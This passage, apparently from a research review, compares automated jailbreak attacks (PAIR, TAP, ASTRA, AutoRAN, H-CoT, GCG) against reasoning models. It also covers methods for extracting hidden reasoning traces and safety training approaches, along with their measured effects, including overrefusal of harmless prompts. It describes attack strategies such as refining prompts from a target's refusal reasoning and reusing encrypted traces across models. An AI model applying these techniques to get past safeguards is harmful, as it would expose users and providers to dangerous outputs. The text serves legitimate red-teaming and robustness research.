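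Refinement clearly helped against GPT-4o. Against Claude Sonnet 4 it added 8 successes out of 100, and chance could explain much of that difference. Against Llama 3, TAP reached 33% and plain repetition 27%. Against the old Vicuna model, TAP did worse than repetition, with 75% compared with 98%. Reasoning was off in these tests, and the comparison that would matter most here also requires running the same attack on the same models with reasoning on.

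### PAIR and TAP are not the hardest test

A model that resists PAIR and TAP may still be vulnerable to a simpler attack. CodeAttack, a static attack, did better than both on every target in the ASTRA comparison. In Luo and Han's experiments, SeqBreak, which also disguises requests in a fixed way, succeeded on 60% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4 with 36 queries, while TAP succeeded on 17% with 80.

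A fixed prompt that disguises a harmful request well can beat an adaptive search that starts from nothing and has few queries, if the target hasn't learned to recognise the disguise. This could explain why the result seems to contradict those from o1 and gpt-oss, where adaptive attacks did much better than fixed ones. Comparing a model's resistance to PAIR with its resistance to a published template mostly shows whether its developer has dealt with that template yet.

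PAIR and TAP also start each request without any lessons from earlier ones. Liu and colleagues' method, ASTRA, adds a memory. After each attempt, a language model analyses why it worked or failed and stores the lesson in one of three libraries, for effective, promising and ineffective strategies. For each new request, ASTRA looks up lessons from similar requests and includes them in the attacker model's instructions. With GLM-4.5, an open model, as the attacker, ASTRA succeeded on 86% of requests against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 37.5% for TAP. Its successes took an average of 2.2 queries, compared with TAP's 7.2.

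The libraries were empty at the start, so ASTRA learned all of this from the targets during the test. Its 10 queries per request aren't quite comparable to PAIR's 10, because by the last of the 400 requests it could draw on what it had learned from hundreds of earlier ones. A real attacker could do the same, which makes ASTRA's figures more informative about the actual risk than PAIR's.

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, by Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, has the attacker do more of the reasoning by applying methods for scaling inference-time compute to the search for a jailbreak. The attacker decides which lines of reasoning to pursue using a loss, a number that measures how close a prompt is to producing the harmful reply. This is much finer feedback than PAIR gets from its yes-or-no judge. The paper reports state-of-the-art success rates against many models, including some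 whose developers use inference-time compute to make them more robust. Black-box attackers can't normally compute a loss on the target, so they would have to use a substitute model whose internals they can read and hope that the prompts also work on the target.

Single-turn results also don't reliably predict how a model will handle attacks that unfold over a conversation. Cisco found that multi-turn attacks succeeded 55 percentage points more often than single-turn ones against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but 35 points less often against Amazon's Nova Lite. Gemini 3 Pro is a reasoning model and by far the more capable of the two, so its ability didn't protect it from multi-turn attacks. For a model like o3, a low success rate for PAIR or TAP wouldn't show how well it resists a multi-turn attack like Crescendo.

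### What happens as attackers improve

The capability-gap curve implies that a model becomes less safe after its release as open models improve, even if nobody changes it. Suppose a target scores 85% and the best attacker anyone can download scores 62%. The curve gives an attack success rate of 5%. The rate rises to 13% if someone releases an open model that scores 75%, and to 31% when open models catch up with the target. On o3's own line, the same progress raises the rate from 37% to 67%. Training the new open models to refuse would hardly slow this rise, because an attacker can train the refusals away, as Panfilov and colleagues did.

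Panfilov and colleagues warn that human red-teamers, by contrast, may stop finding the weaknesses of future models, because human ability stays roughly constant while targets improve. A developer that relied on human testing could then conclude that its model was robust when the testers were not capable enough to break it. To avoid this, the developer would need attacker models about as capable as the model under test.

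The prompt-injection test by Kurakin and colleagues fits this well, since Gemini 4 Argon looked completely robust until the attackers used Gemini 4 Argon too. Prompt injection is a different kind of attack, so the result can't confirm the curve, but it shows the same sharp change when the attacker matches the target.

A weaker attacker can also close some of the gap by trying more often. An attack that succeeds on 5% of requests with 25 attempts each would succeed on about 40% with 250 attempts if every request were equally hard, and on fewer if some were harder than others. Extra attempts cost little when the attacker model runs on the attacker's own machine, and the target's provider can limit them only by noticing the pattern or restricting the account.

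Developers improve their defences too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* compares how much attackers and defenders gain from more computing power. The defenders use adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks that worked on it. Attackers gained more for every model in the study, but the paper finds some signs that the balance could shift towards defenders in the long run, as adversarially trained models get larger.

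The curve becomes less useful as models improve because MMLU-Pro has a ceiling. Near it, a few ambiguous or wrongly marked questions can change a model's logit noticeably without reflecting any difference in ability. Two models that score 88% and 90% are only 0.2 logits apart, so the curve treats them as almost evenly matched, even if one is much better at long and difficult tasks. Predicting how GPT-6.2 Astra would fare against a current open attacker would require a harder benchmark and a new set of attacks.

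## Is it the safety reasoning that lowers attack success?

Comparing o3 with another company's model can't show whether reasoning over safety rules protects o3, because the two models differ in too many other ways. Experiments on small open models can vary the training while keeping the starting model the same. In these experiments, training a model to reason about safety made PAIR much less successful, and reinforcement learning with reasoning worked better than either supervised training with reasoning or reinforcement learning without it. The ability to reason did not protect models by itself. TAP prompts, probably stored ones, succeeded in about four in five attempts against the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, far more often than against related models that answer immediately.

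### Copying safety reasoning into small models

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* follows OpenAI's training method with one important change. OpenAI's model wrote its own training examples, but in this paper a stronger reasoning model (the teacher) writes them for a small chat model that doesn't yet reason (the student). As in OpenAI's method, only the writer of the examples sees the safety rules. Llama Guard filters the examples and, in some experiments, supplies the reward for a reinforcement learning stage.

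They then ran PAIR for eight rounds on a subset of AdvBench requests. Against Llama 3.2 1B, it succeeded on 88% of requests before the training and 68% after. Against Qwen 2.5 7B, success fell from 68% to 18%. The paper doesn't give the number of requests, but all four percentages are even, which would fit a test of 50. If so, the 95% interval for the drop is roughly 4 to 36 percentage points for Llama and 33 to 67 for Qwen. Both students probably became more robust, but the size of Llama's gain is very uncertain.

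The larger student also gained more, but perhaps not because of its size, since the two students had different teachers. Llama learned from an 8B model. The paper names a 70B Qwen model as the other student's teacher, but its list of teachers includes no Qwen model of that size.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment compares a chat model only with the same model after extra safety training, not with a version trained to refuse the same requests without reasoning about them. The drop in attack success therefore shows that the extra training as a whole works on these two models, but some of the drop may come from having more safety data.

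### Where the remaining unsafe answers come from

The trained students responded inconsistently to the same harmful prompt, which helps an attacker who can try repeatedly. Over eight sampled responses per prompt, they answered safely more than half of the time on many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try. The unsafe responses usually contained reasoning too, so the students had learned to write a safety analysis without always reaching a safe answer.

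To find out where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers ran each trained student and its original version on the same response and measured how much their predictions for each token differed. The predictions differed less on unsafe responses than on safe ones. The models' internal activity at the end of the response showed the same pattern more clearly. The researchers conclude that the unsafe behaviour is left over from the original model.

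They turned this into a defence that generates eight responses and returns the one whose internal activity is least like the original model's. On three sets of fixed harmful prompts, it cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35%, but it also lowered scores by about 8% on tests of mathematics and about 11% on tests of general knowledge. It still cut attack success by 22% to 48% in students that had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement learning had not removed the leftover behaviour.

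A response's similarity to the original model doesn't prove that the original model caused it. The training teaches students to write refusals that cite rules, so any response without such a refusal will tend to resemble the original model, whatever its cause. But one control supports the researchers' view that the problem is related to learning to reason. The same selection method hardly helped when they used it on ordinary chat models, comparing each with its version before chat training.

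The defence made almost no difference to PAIR, which still succeeded on 66% of requests against Llama and 18% against Qwen. This may be because PAIR can keep rewriting a prompt until nearly all eight responses to it are unsafe, which leaves few or no safe responses to choose from.

### Separating reasoning from reinforcement learning

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, supply the missing comparison with safety training that doesn't involve reasoning. They trained several versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the same prompts with about the same amount of computation:

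- The supervised version learned to imitate reasoning traces and answers written by DeepSeek-R1.
- The version with reinforcement learning but no reasoning learned from rewards for its answers.
- The version called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety) learned from the same rewards but reasoned before answering.

A moderation classifier supplied the reward for harmful requests, and a different model rewarded helpful answers to harmless ones. Both scored only the final answer. Before this training, TARS also went through a short supervised stage in which it imitated traces from DeepSeek-R1 that didn't have to be safe. None of the versions received written safety rules, so the experiment tests reasoning about safety in general, not the use of a safety specification.

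Kim and colleagues attacked each version with PAIR, GCG and two other methods, using 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. For PAIR, a 7B model that does not refuse requests served as both attacker and judge, and it received only the target's final answers. To detect overrefusal, they also measured how often each version answered the harmless prompts in XSTest. They repeated the training with five different proportions of harmful prompts and plotted resistance to attacks against the rate of answering harmless prompts.

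TARS had the best combination of the two, both on average and against PAIR and GCG separately. Averaged over the four attacks, reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than supervised training with reasoning. So the training method mattered more than whether the model wrote out its reasoning, but reasoning still helped when the training method was the same. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning itself contributes, although the researchers show the comparison only as curves and don't give a number for the difference.

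The harmless prompts were essential. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on harmful prompts alone, its reasoning became very short and it started refusing almost anything, including a question about how to shoot a goal in football. An attacker model would have had little success against it, but the refusals would not have come from good reasoning.

As the researchers raised the proportion of harmful prompts, the models resisted more attacks but reasoned for less time, so longer reasoning was not what made them safer. The models also refused more harmless requests.

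### Why PAIR and GCG rank the methods differently

Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than supervised training with reasoning against PAIR, but worse against GCG. The table compares TARS with the supervised version, both trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Success rates are shares of responses. A trace counts as complete if the model marked where its reasoning ended.

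| | TARS | Supervised, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR: responses with a complete trace | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| PAIR: attack success when the trace was complete | 5.6% | 27.0% |
| GCG: responses with a complete trace | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| GCG: attack success when the trace was complete | 7.2% | 17.3% |
| GCG: attack success when it was incomplete | 16.2% | 21.1% |

PAIR barely disrupted the reasoning, so whether an attack succeeded depended on how well the model judged a disguised request. The supervised version nearly always finished its reasoning but still gave a harmful answer more than a quarter of the time. Kim and colleagues found that supervised training generalised poorly beyond its training prompts. Reinforcement learning seems to prepare a model better than supervised training for new disguises, even when the model doesn't reason.

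The researchers aimed GCG at a different part of the response. They used it to make the model begin a harmful answer where its reasoning should start, because targeting the final answer would have meant computing through a reasoning trace that can exceed 1,000 tokens. A reasoning model sometimes wrote the harmful answer in place of its reasoning, ended the reasoning section, and then wrote a second, safe answer. A model without reasoning writes only one answer, so it can't follow a harmful answer with a safe one.

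Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, which counted only the text after the reasoning. GCG needs white-box access, and an attacker with that access can read the harmful answer in the reasoning trace as easily as the safe one after it. Combining the GCG rows in the table gives an overall success rate of 10.0% against TARS and 17.6% against the supervised version, but both figures may understate how often the attacker obtained a harmful answer.

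The GCG results also suggest that some of the protection doesn't depend on a normal reasoning trace. When the attack left TARS without a complete trace, about 84% of its responses were still safe. Kim and colleagues also found that, before writing any reasoning, TARS distinguished attack prompts from harmless ones more clearly than the other versions did. They suspect that learning to reason helpfully changes how the whole model represents a prompt. If so, reasoning might be useful mainly during training, and less when the model answers. Running PAIR on a finished TARS model with its reasoning switched off would help show how much of the protection comes from each.

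### Safety training for a model that already reasons

The student models in the previous two studies had to learn how to reason. In the EOPSA experiments, Liu and colleagues changed the safety training of Qwen3-4B, which could already reason. Their training cut the success of both PAIR and TAP from just over a quarter of requests to none. Because the model reasoned both before and after the training, the improvement can't come merely from having a chain of thought.

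Some of the drop in attack success came with more refusals of harmless prompts, which rose from 0% to 2.8% on XSTest and from 2.4% to 9.6% on OKTest, a similar set. The model trained with STAR-1, a rival method that also stopped every TAP attack, refused 16% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The model trained with ThinkSafe, another rival, refused only 1.6%, but TAP succeeded against it on 10 of 100 requests. The remaining differences between these methods under PAIR and TAP may partly reflect how readily each model refuses.

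Liu and colleagues also looked at which words in EOPSA's training examples mattered. The teacher is a copy of the model with refusal guidelines, and they sorted the places where its next word differed strongly from the student's. In some, the teacher switched from doing the task to checking it, such as by writing "consider" where the student would have written "start". Others involved ordinary grammar, such as articles and punctuation.

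In a separate experiment, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on one kind of word at a time. Its average resistance on four fixed safety benchmarks was 54% before training. Training only on words that marked a turn towards checking raised this to 89%, although these words averaged less than one token per training example. Training only on grammatical words raised it to 76%.

This is unusually direct evidence that the content of the reasoning matters, because the model improved most when it learned to stop and assess the request. The gain from grammatical words shows that other changes also help, perhaps because even a small word can make the rest of a sentence safer. The experiment used fixed prompts, so it doesn't show which words would help most against PAIR.

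The methods again ranked differently against GCG. Like STAR-1, a method called OPSA left Qwen3-4B less resistant to GCG than it had been before safety training. The model resisted 79 of 100 requests before training, 63 after OPSA, 83 after EOPSA and 88 after ThinkSafe. OPSA and STAR-1 both did very well against PAIR and TAP, so a developer who tested only those attacks would have missed that both methods made the model more vulnerable to GCG.

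### Reasoning models without special safety training

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three reasoning models with related models that don't reason. Across 35 kinds of test prompt, attacks succeeded slightly less often against the reasoning models (42.5%) than against the others (45.5%). TAP, however, succeeded 63% of the time against the reasoning models and 31% against the others.

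The three families differ widely, which the average does not show. The study gives only percentages, but each corresponds to a whole number of successes in 27 attempts, as the table shows.

| Family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 1 of 27 (3.7%) | 22 of 27 (81.5%) |
| Qwen (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and QwQ-32B) | 11 of 27 (40.7%) | 22 of 27 (81.5%) |
| Llama (Llama 3.3 70B and Nemotron Super 49B) | 13 of 27 (48.1%) | 7 of 27 (25.9%) |

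The DeepSeek models are the best matched, with the same number of parameters and release dates about a month apart. The Qwen comparison pairs a reasoning model with one specialised for coding. In the Llama family, Meta made the 70B chat model and NVIDIA made the smaller reasoning model, so their safety training may differ considerably. The Llama result could also be due to chance. Even if all 27 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 47 percentage points in favour of the reasoning model to 3 points against it.

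### Did the attack adapt to each target?

Krishna and colleagues probably tested with stored TAP prompts, although TAP normally rewrites its prompts for each target. They used garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Its current documentation describes a live version of TAP, which needs two additional models to write and evaluate prompts and is off by default. It also describes TAPCached, which is on by default and sends the target a stored list of prompts from earlier TAP runs. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* includes only the stored version.

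The numbers also fit a replay of stored prompts. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists nine attempts in total for a TAPCached test of another model, which suggests nine stored prompts. Krishna and colleagues sampled each test three times, so nine prompts would make 27 attempts. They name no attacker model or evaluator for TAP. The replay remains an inference because they don't state which version they ran and the documentation is newer than their experiment, but a live search fits the evidence much less well.

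If the researchers did replay stored prompts, the attack was static, so the result can't show that TAP searches more effectively when the target reasons. It also wouldn't support their suggestion that TAP may have exploited the models' chains of thought, because the prompts wouldn't have been refined using these models' responses. The 81.5% would be a share of attempts with old prompts, which isn't comparable to TAP's success rates per request in other studies.

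The test may also cover only one topic, since the live version of TAP in garak comes with a single default request, for bomb-making instructions, and the stored prompts may all pursue that request too. Krishna and colleagues write that they counted only full compliance as a success, but garak's default detector for these prompts relies on keyword matching, using phrases from ChatGPT refusals in a dataset used to train Vicuna. It could therefore count a reasoning model as jailbroken when the model had declined in different words.

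The DeepSeek result is still hard to dismiss. R1 was jailbroken 22 times and V3 only once. Each prompt was tried three times, so R1's 22 successful attacks must have come from at least eight of the nine prompts, not from one unusually good one. DeepSeek's training of R1 evidently left it more vulnerable to these prompts than V3, or at least less likely to refuse them in the expected words.

A chain of thought helps a model work out what request a complicated prompt contains, but how the model responds depends on what its training rewarded. If the rewards were mainly for solving problems, it may treat an elaborately disguised harmful request as another set of instructions to carry out. Safety training can teach it to use the same ability to judge whether it should help. That would explain why reasoning improved resistance in TARS but came with much lower resistance in R1, though nobody has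 tested this explanation on R1.

### Do results from small models apply to o3?

The effect probably has the same direction in larger models. Safety training that involved reasoning reduced PAIR's success on models from two families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also trained larger versions of Qwen3, and average resistance on the fixed benchmarks rose from 80% to 99% with 14 billion parameters and from 74% to nearly 100% with 32 billion. OpenAI's ablations, which removed parts of the safety training, also support this. Kim and colleagues' result is more impressive than the small size of their target, TARS, suggests, because their attacker had more than four times as many parameters.

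The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Deliberative alignment could work better on o3 than on the small students, which may copy the form of their teacher's safety analysis without being able to do it well. OpenAI trained o3, a strong reasoning model, with reinforcement learning as well as supervised training. But the students were so easy to jailbreak before the safety training that almost any competent version of it might have improved them a lot, and a frontier model that already has good refusal training has less to gain.

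Panfilov and colleagues' results for o3 are another reason not to assume that the drop in attack success on Qwen 2.5 7B, from 68% to 18%, would carry over to other models. Their capability-gap curve predicts a drop that large if a target's MMLU-Pro score rises from 50% to 79%. o3 showed no such advantage over ordinary chat models of equal ability.

The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The student experiment compares a model with itself before extra safety training, while the capability-gap study compares o3 with other models that have their own safety training. Deliberative alignment might make o3 much harder to jailbreak and still leave it no more robust than its ability would suggest. The tests also differed, since the students faced AdvBench's blunt requests, which a model can easily match to a rule, while o3 faced HarmBench requests and some far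 more capable attackers. The student results support the claim that training on safety reasoning helps, but we can't estimate from them how much it helps o3, and OpenAI has not published PAIR or TAP results for a version of o3 without it.

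## Does the reasoning trace help the attacker?

Training a model to reason about safety can make it much harder to jailbreak, but attackers can try to exploit the reasoning text. Warnings about this often conflate three claims. The first is that the trace may contain harmful material that the answer leaves out. The second is that the trace may reveal why the target refused, which would help the attacker write the next prompt. The third is that text resembling a trace may steer a model when an attacker puts it in the prompt. Hiding the trace keeps its harmful material from the attacker as long as the trace stays hidden. Hiding it has had little measured effect on how well attackers refine their prompts, and it can't stop them from writing their own traces.

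### Harmful material in the trace

Wu and Xiang scored the final answers and the reasoning traces of their 12 open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) separately. When they scored the final answers, longer reasoning helped or did no harm. It helped against prompt injection and also against prompt extraction, in which an attacker tries to make the model reveal a secret in its instructions. QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and 80% with 16,000.

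Judged by their reasoning traces, the models became less safe in all three tests as they reasoned for longer. R1-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, resisted about 90% of prompt injections in its traces with 100 tokens of reasoning, but fewer than 20% with 16,000. The decline on harmful requests was smaller, at 20% to 40%.

The paper explains this with a short probability argument. Call some tokens malicious, such as those that spell out a secret, and let E(L) be the event that at least one of them appears in the first L tokens of the trace. A trace with a malicious token among its first 100 tokens also has one among its first 101, so the probability of E(L) can never fall as L grows. If each token also carries a risk of at least p, whatever came before it, then

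P(E(L)) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

This is the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts, with tokens in place of prompts. If the risk is exactly 1 in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one malicious token is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

The claim that the probability can't fall is correct when comparing a trace with a longer version of the same trace. It applies to Wu and Xiang's experiment, where the short traces were the beginnings of longer ones. But a model set to a higher reasoning effort may write a different trace from the start, and that longer trace could be safer.

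The formula assumes that the risk never drops below p. But a model that has recognised a request as harmful and started planning a refusal should be less likely to write out instructions than one still working on the task. The results on harmful requests also don't fit a constant risk. If the risk were constant, a 2% failure rate at 100 tokens would grow to 96% at 16,000, a much steeper rise than the models showed. The risk must differ between requests, fall as the reasoning goes on, or both. The idea of a malicious token also suits passwords better than dangerous instructions, because a trace can name a weapon and still end in a refusal to help build one.

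How much an exposed trace matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and Xiang point out that in prompt injection the attacker usually wants to change the model's output, so an injected instruction does little damage if the model only considers it in the trace. But a secret or a set of dangerous instructions is useful to the attacker even if it appears only in the trace.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, showed that a commercial model's hidden trace can contain such material too. They sent Claude Opus 4.8 a reworded HarmBench request about car theft and recovered its reasoning. The answer contained only advice for car makers, but the trace described weaknesses that thieves exploit. This is a single proof of concept, so it doesn't show how often hidden traces contain such material.

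A model trained only to keep its answers safe may still reason through a harmful topic in its trace. Developers have a reason to tolerate this, since penalising harmful material in the trace could teach the model to disguise its reasoning.

An attacker who has already jailbroken the answer may gain little from the trace. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, judged answers and traces separately for seven attacks on three open models. The two success rates never differed by more than 2.7 percentage points. PAIR, for example, got a harmful answer from Qwen3-8B on 32.0% of requests and a harmful trace on 31.3%. These similar rates suggest that a successful attack usually affects both, though they could hide differences on individual requests.

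A visible trace also doesn't necessarily make a model unsafe overall. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) counted a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer was harmful, which puts reasoning models at a disadvantage. Even so, the three safest of the 32 open models it tested were reasoning models: gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120B. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs were among the least safe, so a developer's safety training probably matters more than whether a model has a visible trace.

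### What the attacker learns from a refusal

The best evidence on whether a trace helps an attacker refine its prompts comes from *AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The attacker model was a version of Qwen3-8B with its refusals removed. It could try up to ten prompts for each request, and the target saw each one in a new conversation, as in PAIR.

Before contacting the target, the attacker model writes its own rough reasoning about how to carry out the request, then uses it to write the first prompt. After a bare refusal, it starts again. If the refusal comes with visible reasoning, the attacker looks for the objections in it and rewrites the prompt to address them. If the target answers but doesn't give enough, the attacker makes the prompt more explicit. The attacker model also judges the replies during the search, scoring them from 1 to 10 and accepting any that score 7 or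 more.

By the attacker model's own scores, AutoRAN succeeded on every request from all three benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) against o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It needed an average of 1.00 to 1.06 prompts against o3. Liang and colleagues then had other judges score the accepted replies. The table shows the success rates on 50 HarmBench requests.

| Target | Attacker model as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama Guard |
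|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% | 96% | 94% | 72% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 94% | 88% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 92% | 66% |

For o3, the result ranges from 72% to 100% depending on the judge. Liang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to replies that outlined a method without producing the finished text requested. Llama Guard's figures may also be too low, since it missed almost half of the real jailbreaks in the original PAIR study.

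Even the lowest figures are high for an attacker with 8 billion parameters. In the ASTRA comparison, PAIR succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only 4% of requests with the same number of queries, though the threshold for success was stricter.

### What happened when the trace was hidden

*AutoRAN*'s abstract attributes the target models' vulnerability to the transparency of their reasoning. To test this, Liang and colleagues repeated the attack without giving the attacker model any of the target's reasoning. GPT-4o judged the results.

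| Target and benchmark | Success, reasoning visible | Success, reasoning hidden | Average prompts, visible | Average prompts, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, AdvBench | 100% | 96% | 1.70 | 1.86 |
| o4-mini, StrongREJECT | 96.3% | 94.4% | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| o4-mini, HarmBench | 100% | 96% | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AdvBench | 96% | 92% | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, StrongREJECT | 94.4% | 90.7% | 1.56 | 1.76 |
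| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HarmBench | 92% | 86% | 1.76 | 1.98 |

With 50 or 54 requests per benchmark, each drop is only one to three requests, which could easily be chance. But all six drops go in the same direction, so the reasoning probably helped the attacker a little. Across the six rows, hiding it reduced the attacker's successes from 297 to 285.

The exposed reasoning therefore can't be the main cause of AutoRAN's success. It matters even less for o3. On AdvBench and HarmBench, the attacker's first prompt always worked, so the attacker never used o3's refusal reasoning.

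Liang and colleagues argue in an appendix that many attacks on the more robust models would fail if the models' reasoning traces were hidden. They note that 14 of the successes against o4-mini on HarmBench (28%) involved a rewrite based on the model's refusal reasoning. But when they hid the reasoning, AutoRAN lost only two successes on that benchmark, so in most of the 14 cases the attacker could have succeeded without seeing it.

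The experiment is probably better evidence about summaries than about full traces. OpenAI doesn't return o4-mini's raw trace, so the attacker presumably read a summary, and a full trace might have been more useful. On the other hand, AutoRAN without the trace starts again after any refusal, even one that includes an explanation. An attacker that used those explanations might have lost less by not having the trace.

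A larger limitation is that AutoRAN already succeeded so often that the trace could add little. The trace might help a weaker attack on a more robust target much more. PAIR would be a good test because it learns from failed attempts and often fails against models with strong safety training. Researchers could run it twice on an open reasoning model, giving the attacker model the target's trace in only one of the runs.

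### Traces written by the attacker

Liang and colleagues also removed the reasoning that the attacker model generates before its first prompt. On AdvBench, the attack success rate fell to 8% against o3, 12% against o4-mini and 24% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. AutoRAN therefore depends far more on the attacker's reasoning than on anything the target reveals.

Liang and colleagues conclude that this text puts the target into a mode where it carries out the task without its safety checks. But the attacker model also takes much of the content of its first prompt from this reasoning. Without it, the prompt may have been too vague to get a harmful answer, even from a target that would comply. Comparing this version with prompts that have the same content but don't resemble reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

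They also offer evidence from Qwen3-8B's token probabilities. They took the first 48 tokens from two kinds of trace, one where the model considered the safety of a plain harmful request and one where it started working on the request after an AutoRAN prompt. They then measured how likely the model was to write each opening after each prompt. Averaged over ten requests, the typical probability per token of the safety opening fell from 43% after the plain request to 8% after the AutoRAN prompt, while that of the task opening rose from 2% to 41%.

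Each opening came from the model's response to one of the two prompts, so it was bound to be more likely after that prompt than after the other. The shift therefore confirms that a successful attack changes how the trace begins, but not that the prompt works because it resembles a trace.

In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked models using material based on models' displayed reasoning. On 50 dangerous requests, the attack cut o1's refusal rate from 98% to below 2% in some tests, and DeepSeek-R1's from about 20% to 4%. They also found that o1 refused less often after later updates even without the attack, so comparing versions could exaggerate the attack's effect.

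Trace-like text in the user's prompt helps the attacker only slightly by itself. Li and colleagues found that adding it to the prompt raised attack success by only 2.8% to 5.0%, while placing it at the start of the model's own response raised success by 34.6% to 41.4%. They used the same general method for every target and didn't refine the text, which may explain why their result for prompts is so much weaker than those of H-CoT and AutoRAN. The larger effect depends on an interface that lets users write the beginning of the model's response. Providers can remove that feature without hiding any reasoning.

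Several later attacks succeeded without reading the target's trace:

- Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, present a successor to H-CoT called AE-CoT, which succeeded on 54% of 50 AdvBench requests against GPT-5, compared with 36% for H-CoT.
- *SAGE-CoT*, an anonymous conference submission, reports 90% success against o3-mini.
- *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports 94% on HarmBench against both o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

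Attacks can succeed without using a model's reasoning trace, even when the trace is fully public. *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-based Safety Guardrails* reports success rates above 90% on the gpt-oss models from attacks that manipulate the input. Anyone can read those models' traces, but the simplest of these attacks don't adapt to them.

An attacker can also develop prompts on an open model and use them on a closed one. Lin and colleagues developed prompts on Qwen3-8B and sent the successful ones to o4-mini. Prompts from their method worked on 64.0% of requests, AutoRAN's on 50.0%, H-CoT's on 43.3% and PAIR's on 18.7%. Their method uses Qwen3-8B's trace and internal activity, which OpenAI cannot hide. AutoRAN did much better when it attacked o4-mini directly, which suggests that access to the target's replies is useful even if its trace is not.

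### Training against these attacks

Liang and colleagues also used AutoRAN to produce training data for Qwen3-8B. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on a mix of successful attacks and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. AutoRAN's success rate fell from 100% to 8%. Training on the original harmful requests, without AutoRAN's rewriting, lowered it only to 76%. The model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest rose slightly, from 9.2% to 10.8%.

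The improvement depended on the attacker's framing, the story it tells about why it wants the information. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model on attacks with four framings and tested it on four others. Attacks succeeded 6% to 10% of the time with the framings it had seen and 86% to 92% of the time with those it hadn't. The model had apparently learned to recognise particular stories rather than the harmful requests behind them.

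Deliberative alignment did generalise to unfamiliar encodings and languages in OpenAI's tests, but those tests used fixed prompts. AutoRAN writes a new prompt for each request and revises it if necessary. Qwen3-8B is also a small model, and it learned from examples of attacks without a safety specification. Testing unseen framings on a model trained with OpenAI's full method would show whether reasoning over rules generalises any better.

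A strict system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation, can also provide some protection. Liang and colleagues gave the targets one that warned about the kind of framing AutoRAN uses. On AdvBench, AutoRAN's success rate fell from 96% to 8% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 100% to 20% against Qwen3-8B. But Claude's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.6% to 22.1%, and Qwen's from 10.8% to 25.3%. The researchers don't report whether an attacker that adapted to the new prompt would have succeeded.

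### How well hidden are hidden traces?

Hiding a trace protects its contents only if attackers can't recover them. Wu and Xiang cite a public competition in which people tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their reasoning. Both models revealed it at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

In early July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found a much more efficient way to recover hidden reasoning. Providers return this reasoning to customers as encrypted text, which the customer sends back with the next message so the model can continue from it. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the encrypted text also worked in other conversations and often with other models. The researchers passed it from a well-protected model to a weaker one from the same provider and got the weaker model to write out the reasoning. On 120 programming problems, the recovered traces were usually about as long as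 the provider's token counts implied, which suggests they were nearly complete.

The researchers told the providers before publishing, and the attack then stopped working. But *EchoCoT* (2026) describes a way to get nearly word-for-word reasoning from the target model itself, without using a weaker model. In September, *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) used extracted traces to compare how frontier models reason. OpenAI has since reported a large drop in successful extractions from GPT-6.2 Astra in its internal test. Even so, Panfilov and colleagues argue that encryption cannot fully protect a trace that a model must reread later, because someone may persuade the model to repeat it.

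Some methods recover only a substitute for the model's reasoning trace. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) studies whether prompts alone can induce a model to show reasoning that is useful for training another model. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) trains a separate model to write plausible traces from answers, with or without a summary. These substitutes are useful for distillation if a student model can learn from them, but they would be less useful for finding out why a target refused, because an invented trace could give the wrong reason.

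Hidden reasoning can also cause harm without anyone reading it, if the model can use tools while it reasons. Wu and Xiang simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside services while reasoning. As Phi-4-reasoning's reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of prompt injections it resisted fell from 100% to about 87%. The tools were simulated, so this is only preliminary evidence about models with real tool access.

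### Should providers show the trace?

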